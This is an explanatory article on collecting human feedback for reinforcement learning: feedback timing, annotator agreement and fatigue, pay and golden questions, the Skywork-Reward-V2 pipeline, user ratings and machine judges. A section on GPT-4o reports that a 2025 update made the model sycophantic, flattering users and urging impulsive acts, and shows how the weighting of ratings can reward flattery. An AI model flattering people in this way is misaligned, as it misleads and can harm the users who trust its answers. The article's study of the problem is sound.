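The timing of feedback depends on who starts the exchange. An agent that asks for feedback can collect a predictable number of answers, but it interrupts the trainer. Bignold and colleagues describe a study by Cakmak and Thomaz in which a stream of questions from the agent bored and frustrated people, some of whom said they began to "turn their brain off". A trainer who volunteers feedback can respond as soon as something happens, but may give very little.

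In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches at the German Aerospace Center. Participants wore virtual-reality headsets and sorted objects by colour in a simulated workshop. A robot brought them crates and took the sorted ones away, crossing the paths of two other robots. For up to 15 minutes, participants judged whether the robot had kept enough distance, choosing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button each time.

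The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups. In one, the question appeared after every third crate the robot delivered to a conveyor belt. In the other, participants could open the question whenever they wanted. Of the 48 people who finished, the researchers excluded four who gave no feedback from the analysis. The remaining 21 in the prompted group and 23 in the voluntary group were all recruited within the institute.

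Afterwards, participants filled in questionnaires on how safe and how much in control they had felt. They also completed the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task was. The program recorded how long each answer took and how close the robot had come to a collision in the previous five seconds. It measured the threat as 1 divided by the time to collision, so a robot two seconds from a collision scored 0.5 and a robot half a second away scored 2.

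Prompted participants gave 9.2 answers on average, and volunteers gave 5.2. The prompted participants' answers were also more positive (93% against 78%). The researchers estimated the other differences with Bayesian models. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model is right.

| Difference, volunteered minus prompted | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
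|---|---|---|
| Workload | −0.15 | −0.78 to 0.48 |
| Time per answer (logarithm) | −0.10 | −0.17 to 0.39 |
| How strongly answers followed perceived safety | 1.0 | 0.13 to 1.9 |
| How strongly answers followed sense of control | −0.34 | −1.1 to 0.46 |
| Change in answers as the threat to the participant rose | 0.16 | −0.01 to 0.35 |

Only the estimate for perceived safety has an interval that excludes zero. Feeling safer had almost no effect on the answers in the prompted group (0.07 on the model's scale), but an effect of about 1.07 in the volunteer group. If one unit of perceived safety is a standard deviation, a volunteer who felt one unit less safe than average would give about 55% positive answers, compared with 78% for an average volunteer. The same difference would barely change a prompted participant's share from 93%.

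Coroiu and colleagues conclude that volunteered feedback contains more useful information than answers to prompts, even though there was less of it. They also note that two features of the prompts may have encouraged positive answers. The question appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, and it asked whether the distance had been "sufficient", which was always true in a sense because the robot stopped before any collision. A prompt right after a close pass might have drawn more useful answers. The experiment therefore shows a weakness of prompts on a fixed schedule, which a program that chose its questions might avoid.

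The exclusions also favour volunteered feedback. Coroiu and colleagues do not report which group the four participants who gave no feedback were in, but it is easier to stay silent when nobody asks for feedback. In practice, a robot would learn nothing from people who do so.

The researchers write that volunteers were more sensitive to violations of physical safety, but the estimates suggest the opposite. As expected, prompted participants gave slightly fewer positive answers as the threat to them rose (−0.11). The estimate for volunteers was 0.16 higher, at about 0.05, so their answers barely depended on the threat. The intervals are too wide to support either conclusion.

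Volunteers may have been expressing a general feeling about the robot. Their feedback would then match a questionnaire about the whole session without identifying what the robot did wrong. Training a reward model requires feedback that shows which behaviour to change. The researchers did not train a robot on the answers, so they could not show which set of feedback was better for learning.

They also claim that prompting collected more feedback without additional effort, but the data don't establish this. The interval for workload includes a moderate difference in either direction. The interval for time per answer runs from 16% shorter to 48% longer for volunteers. Its printed estimate of −0.10 is probably a misprint for 0.10, which is close to the middle of the interval. Even if each answer took equally long in both groups, the prompted group would have spent about 76% more time answering,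 because it answered more often.

### Workload and the resulting agent

An interface can produce a better agent by making the trainer work harder, so a fair comparison has to measure the agent's performance and the trainer's effort. Coroiu and colleagues also reviewed studies in which people gave feedback to robots. They screened 199 publications from 2020 to 2025 and kept 20, all of which involved real participants and reported measures of both the human and the robot.

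| What the studies measured about people and their feedback | Number of the 20 studies |
|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | 8 |
| Satisfaction | 5 |
| Cognitive load | 5 |
| Correctness of feedback | 2 |
| Timing of feedback | 1 |
| Trust | 1 |
| Perceived safety | 1 |

The review lists four of the five studies that measured cognitive load as also measuring the robot's learning or performance. Only one of those four dates from 2025. The share is probably even lower in the wider literature, because the review excluded studies that measured only the robot or only the person.

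The other experiments on form and timing each lack part of this comparison. Zhang and colleagues held labelling time equal and compared the agents, but one way of giving feedback can strain people more than another even when both take the same time. Bignold and colleagues measured advice and engagement without focusing on the agents' performance. The virtual-reality experiment measured workload but did not train a robot. A more complete test would randomly assign people to interfaces, give them equal time, measure their workload and errors, and train an agent on each person's feedback.

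Such a test would also need more participants than usual. The review lists ten of the 20 studies with fewer than 25 participants and describes only five as large. With two groups of 12, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in workload only if the difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, so one interface could be much more tiring than another without the researchers noticing.

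## Annotators, users and datasets in language model training

Developers of language models collect thousands or millions of human judgements by paying annotators, reusing public datasets, or asking users to rate answers. More money or more users will increase the number of judgements, but the extra ones may be careless, or may accurately reflect something other than the developers' goal.

### Hiring and checking annotators

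In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. An earlier OpenAI project had produced summaries that its annotators rated highly but its researchers thought were poor, because the two groups had different ideas of quality. The 2020 team therefore gave annotators detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their labels against the researchers' own. Annotators agreed with researchers on about 77% of the pairs of summaries checked, and researchers agreed with one another on about 73%.

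Doubling the number of labels raised the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, gaining five points by adding labels alone would take about 23 times as many labels.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT (*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, 2022). Applicants took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for people who agreed with them at least 75% of the time on flagging and ranking. The chosen annotators agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, while a separate group who had not taken the test and labelled no training data agreed on 77.3%. Screening may have removed some poor annotators, but these figures don't show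 that it raised agreement.

### Why annotators disagree

An agreement rate of 73% could have very different causes. Each row below assumes that only one of them is at work.

| Cause | Illustration | Same person asked again | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | Everyone clicks on the wrong answer 16% of the time | 73% agreement | More careful annotators |
| Close calls | Every pair has a true reward gap of 1.65 | 73% agreement | More labels |
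| Taste | 84% of people always prefer short answers and 16% always prefer long ones | 100% agreement | Different rewards for different people |

In the last case, a single reward model would learn to score short answers higher, and more labels would not make it suit the other 16%. Majority voting would completely hide these people's preferences.

Asking the same person twice helps to separate taste from the other causes of disagreement, because differences in taste between people can't explain why one person's choice changes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how an assistant should use what it remembers about a person, people chose between answers. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer only 68% of the time, though with so few comparisons the true rate could plausibly be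 from 57% to 79%.

Consistency was especially low for pairs in which one answer had seemed only slightly better, as the Bradley-Terry formula would predict. The researchers therefore tested their models only on pairs with a strong preference, which made the test less noisy but also easier.

Annotators' tastes and backgrounds also affect their feedback. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites studies in which annotators' beliefs and identities influenced which texts they called toxic. It also cites research that found language datasets and models align disproportionately with the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people. On some subjective tasks, models that kept each annotator's view separate did better than models trained on majority votes.

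A developer who checks annotators against an expert may penalise them for having different tastes. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes checking whether each annotator's own judgments are consistent instead. This avoids penalising taste, but it can't detect consistent mistakes, such as always picking the longer answer without reading either.

### Time and fatigue

Judging text takes much longer than comparing two short video clips, which took Christiano and colleagues' contractors a few seconds. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators' median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. At $20 an hour, that is $0.60 to $2.32 per label.

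Speed alone is a poor sign of carelessness. The researchers in that study kept the labels of one unusually fast annotator, an English major and professional reader, because her pace was steady and removing her labels hardly changed the overall results. The steady pace is some evidence against rushing. The small effect of removing her labels is weaker evidence, because removing one person's random answers might not change the results much either.

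Repetitive answers can be a better warning sign that annotators are tiring. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in several batches. At first, their runs of identical labels averaged about 1.4 to 1.5 texts. By the sixth and seventh batches the average was between 1.7 and 1.9, with a clear trend for two of the three people. Agreement fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became more common. A change in the mix of texts could also lengthen the runs, and three people are too few to estimate how quickly annotators usually tire.

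The same check would be easy to apply to preference labels. If a program puts the better answer on the left or right at random, a careful annotator should choose the same side about twice in a row on average. Much longer runs would suggest that she has stopped reading the answers.

The form of the question may also affect fatigue. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), annotators who chose between two answers took 45.2 seconds per example, and the quality of their labels fell by 0.08 per hour on the researchers' measure. Annotators who also recorded their hesitation took 38.1 seconds, and their quality fell by 0.03 per hour. The more detailed format surprisingly took less time, and each group had only five annotators, so the result needs replication.

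Fatigue that makes people answer at random mostly adds noise, but strain could do more lasting damage if it changed everyone's judgement in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that annotators under sustained stress might come to prefer intensely comforting replies. Suppose a calm annotator finds a comforting reply and a measured one equally good, while a stressed annotator gives the comforting reply an extra point of reward. If 40% of the labels come from stressed annotators, the comforting reply wins about 59% of the time, and the reward model scores it 0.37 points higher. Collecting more labels would not remove this bias, as with other errors that annotators share.

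Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no data that confirm this hypothesis. They point out that most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate disturbing content, not from people who rank answers. Some annotators may do both jobs, but public datasets rarely include their workload, their breaks or what they saw earlier that day.

### Pay and hidden test questions

Large companies employ many annotators through contractors. The Nation (2025) quotes an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors, though Google does not publish the number. At one of them, GlobalLogic, full-time "super raters" initially earned $28 to $32 an hour to review and rewrite the output of Google's AI products (Outlook Business, *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*). GlobalLogic later brought in new workers through other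 firms at $18 to $22 an hour.

Cheaper labels save money only if their quality does not fall too far. If experienced raters cost $30 an hour and have an error rate of 10%, the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule implies that replacements at $20 an hour are better value only if their error rate stays below about 17%. This assumes that both groups work equally fast and that their errors are independent.

A developer can also pay annotators a bonus for good work, but then has to measure the quality of that work. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study a contract with a base wage and a bonus for passing a test. The test consists of "golden questions", which are comparisons with a known answer that the developer mixes in with the ordinary ones.

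Adding test questions helps less when annotators can adjust their effort. Suppose the pass mark is 70 correct answers out of 100. An annotator who is right 90% of the time is almost certain to pass, but if she works less carefully and is right only 75% of the time, she still has about a 90% chance of the bonus. In the researchers' model, annotators reduce their effort until they are just good enough, so luck still affects who passes. The variance of the pass-or-fail result then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test questions. If annotators' effort were fixed, it would shrink exponentially.

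A good golden question needs an undisputed answer and must look like the other questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues find such questions by taking the pairs that an existing reward model is most certain about. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model's choice matched the human label for more than 90% of these pairs, which still leaves some wrong or disputed answers. If 5% of the golden answers were wrong, a perfect annotator would have only a 36% chance of getting 20 out of 20, so they recommend that human experts check the questions too.

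The researchers then tested two kinds of hidden question with 90 annotators recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks. Some were ordinary-looking comparisons chosen with the reward model, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". People who got all the ordinary-looking questions right were more accurate on the remaining comparisons than people who missed any, and this gap was larger than the one for the questions with instructions. This suggests that realistic questions are better at identifying careful annotators. The experiment doesn't show that a bonus makes anyone more careful, because it compared people according to how they had answered.

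### Annotators who use AI

A paid annotator can also ask a chatbot for the answer. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had paid people online for written answers, 44 had noticed AI-written text in their data. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so less experienced researchers may have missed it. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

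These figures are for written answers, so they provide little evidence of how many preference labels come from chatbots. But AI use is probably harder to detect in preference labels. The signs that researchers most often cited when they noticed it were a typical AI writing style and unusually fast work, and annotators who only click on their preferred answer leave no writing to examine.

For *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), researchers asked people to judge online posts about well-being. They prohibited AI use, blocked known AI browser agents, flagged anyone who copied the text of a post, and included three attention checks in every 30 posts. They acknowledge that no set of safeguards can completely rule out AI use. A chatbot could pass many attention checks, and would probably also do well on golden questions chosen by a reward model.

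Labels from a chatbot may be more accurate than those from a tired person. But if many annotators use the same few chatbots, they may make the same mistakes, which agreement rates would not reveal.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

Some developers let annotators use AI openly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Skywork AI combined a small number of human labels with automatic filtering of 40 million preference pairs, which it had collected from more than 40 public sources. The company kept 26 million pairs. In over 99% of the pairs, language models had written the prompt, the answers or both. The company then trained eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the 26 million pairs.

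People took part only in the first stage, which had eight rounds. Language models first described each pair by its topic, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was and what a good answer should contain. Human annotators then checked these descriptions and chose the better answer. They had to use a search engine to check factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could consult chatbots but had to make the final decision themselves.

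Each round then went as follows:

1. The developers trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it on the human labels.
2. For each human-labelled pair, a program retrieved similar unlabelled pairs. It took up to eight if the reward model had chosen the wrong answer, and fewer the more confident the model was in the right one.
3. Several language models labelled the new pairs, after seeing similar pairs with human labels as examples. The program combined their votes.

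Step 2 is a form of query selection, because it directs new labels towards cases the reward model gets wrong. For a correct prediction with probability p, the program retrieved 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, which gives four pairs at 60% confidence and one at 90%.

In the second stage, the developers filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. They used the best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-checked labels. If the best model's choice differed from a pair's original label, language models judged the pair again. A pair stayed in the dataset if its label matched the choice of the model trained on human-checked labels and the choice of either the best model or the language model judges.

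### What the human labels cost and contributed

Fewer than 20 annotators worked on the project over about nine months. Labelling each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total, at a cost of $8,000 to $84,000. Some of the researchers labelled pairs without pay, so the full cost was higher. The article also gives an upper limit of 500,000 pairs with full human checking, but at the stated pace the true number must have been much lower.

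The developers trained reward models on different versions of an earlier collection of 16 million pairs to separate the effects of quantity and quality. The table gives each model's average benchmark score out of 100.

| Training data | Start | After round 4 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, unfiltered | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model, without human guidance | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
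| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million unfiltered labeled pairs in the second stage produced no improvement over the reward model from the start of the project. By contrast, 290,000 filtered pairs, or 1.8% of the collection, were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. In a separate test, a reward model trained on nearly all the popular public datasets combined scored 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

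More labels still helped once their quality was high, since scores rose from round to round. But each round also added pairs similar to those the model had got wrong, so the increase can't be due to quantity alone.

Another test compared three ways of collecting human labels in the first round. The reward model began with a score of 71.0. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised it to 71.4. Adding the descriptions of each pair raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure, with search engines and chatbots, raised it to 74.2. The three methods used different sets of pairs, which had produced scores up to 0.6 points apart in a preliminary test, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided labels is not evidence that they helped.

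The developers also relabelled their human-checked pairs by several methods and counted how often the new labels matched the old ones.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

This comparison favours the guided language models. The annotators had used language models to make the original labels, and the examples came from the same set of labels. People working without language models may have been wrong more often or disagreed with the written criteria.

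### How far to trust the Skywork results

All of these figures come from the developers, Liu, Zeng and colleagues. Their best model averaged 88.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model. Other groups had created the benchmarks, which makes it harder to design a flattering test, but the developers ran the comparisons themselves. They removed training pairs that shared a sequence of 13 words or word fragments with a benchmark prompt, which guards against copied questions, though reworded ones could remain.

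Outside these benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter reward model agreed with people 81.2% of the time on a private set of human preferences, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. When the developers used it to train a version of the language model Llama 3.1, that version averaged 40.9 on four tests of its answers, up from 34.4 with the best earlier Skywork reward model. Anyone can test the published reward models, but another team would have to repeat the labelling to check independently what the human labels contributed.

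The definition of quality is also narrow. Annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. They judged each pair by written criteria instead of their own taste, which the developers acknowledge may leave out minority preferences. In the developers' early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led the reward model to rely on irrelevant features such as text format. This finding is preliminary, but it suggests that some of the improvement came from leaving out cases on which people disagree.

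### Ratings from users

Users of a chatbot can judge answers to questions that a hired annotator would not understand. For example, a programmer can tell whether the code she asked for works. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which one she prefers, which costs the developer very little. But a user may click on either answer just to continue, and the developer can't insert golden questions into her conversation to check how reliable her choices are.

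Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to detect careless users by having two different models write the answers. If model A is better than model B, attentive users should choose A more often, while careless users should choose each about half the time. They describe a user's probability of choosing A as

½ + η × (μ − ½)

Here μ is the share of comparisons in which attentive people prefer A, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicks to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.7, a fully attentive user chooses A 70% of the time, and a user with η = 0.5 chooses it 60% of the time.

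Cai and Li's program alternates between two steps. It first estimates each user's attentiveness from her choices and the current estimate of how attentiveness varies among users. It then updates the estimate of that variation. The program needs only the record of which model each user chose, not the text of the answers. The developer keeps the labels of attentive users for training. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the language models.

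The method needs many ratings from each user. Suppose half of all users are fully attentive, the other half click at random, and μ is 0.7. Someone who chooses A in 7 of 10 comparisons has only about a 70% chance of being attentive. For someone who chooses A in 70 of 100, the chance is over 99.9%. Perhaps few people would give that many ratings, just as few of Cobot's trainers gave more than 20 rewards and punishments.

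The developer also has to get μ from another source. A fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 and a mostly careless one with μ = 1 and η = 0.2 both choose A 60% of the time, so the developer can't tell them apart by their choices. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having engineers or language experts label a few dozen comparisons.

In its simplest form, the method assumes that μ is the same for every user. A user who carefully chooses model B because she prefers its shorter answers would then look careless, as would a user whose questions both models answer equally well. The filter could remove minority preferences along with random clicks. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or accounting for their prompts when their questions differ.

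### Flattery in GPT-4o

Attentive users can also give ratings that train a model to behave badly. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had become too agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI (2025) explained the failure in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and added more recent data. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had kept flattery in check, and that user ratings probably made this worse because they can favour agreeable answers. It did not publish separate tests of each change, so its account doesn't establish how much of the flattery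 came from the ratings.

The weight given to user ratings can determine which answer scores higher. In an invented example, an honest answer has a main reward of 1.0 and a user rating of 0.2, while a flattering one has 0.6 and 0.9. If the user rating counts half as much as the main reward, the honest answer wins by 1.10 to 1.05. If it counts 0.7 times as much, the flattering answer wins by 1.23 to 1.14, even though the ratings are the same and none was a mistake.

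Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because its standard evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. The trial was a weak safeguard against this problem because it again measured whether people liked the answers. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery at the time.

Hiring annotators would not have removed the risk entirely. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that people in existing preference datasets were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. The number that training improves can differ from the goal, as with the Tetris trainers who may have worked to lower an uncertainty bar.

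### Machine judges and automatic checks

Developers can avoid some human labelling by having a language model compare answers, as Melikidze and colleagues did for *ActiveUltraFeedback*. In the Skywork project, people checked less than 2% of the pairs in the final dataset, even by the developers' upper limit. Language models and reward models now produce most individual labels in place of people for datasets like this one, though people still provide the examples and check the results.

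Machine judges do best when an answer is objectively right or wrong. Liu, Zeng and colleagues combined the votes of all their language model annotators and compared the result with their best reward model.

| Benchmark | Combined language models | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (PPE Correctness) | 89.6 | 87.2 |
| Difficult knowledge, reasoning, maths and code (JudgeBench) | 87.8 | 83.4 |
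| Human preferences (PPE Preference) | 75.7 | 79.8 |
| Content despite misleading style (RM-Bench) | 89.0 | 96.0 |

The reward model had learned from human-guided labels and did better on human preferences. These results apply to the language models of 2025, and newer ones may be better judges. The developers could not afford to use the latest reasoning models for large-scale labelling.

For some tasks, a program can check the answer without any judge, by comparing a maths solution with the known result or running code through a set of tests. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Liu and colleagues treat it in their statistical survey as one of the main recent extensions of RLHF. The program can check as many attempts as the developer can afford to run. But someone has to supply the correct results and the tests, and code that passes incomplete tests may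 still be wrong.

Such checks can't show which of two correct explanations is clearer or whether a reply is tactful. Skywork's language models classified about three quarters of the first-stage pairs as objective, but many of these involved factual questions that no simple program can check. The remaining quarter depended on taste or context.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers and companies still asked people for such judgements. Google's contractors reviewed and rewrote chatbot answers. Some of them alleged that their ratings were training an automatic system that could replace them, according to Outlook Business. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* collected 972 judgements of which answer each participant would rather receive, and discarded 151 because of missing answers, failed attention checks or other unusual behaviour.
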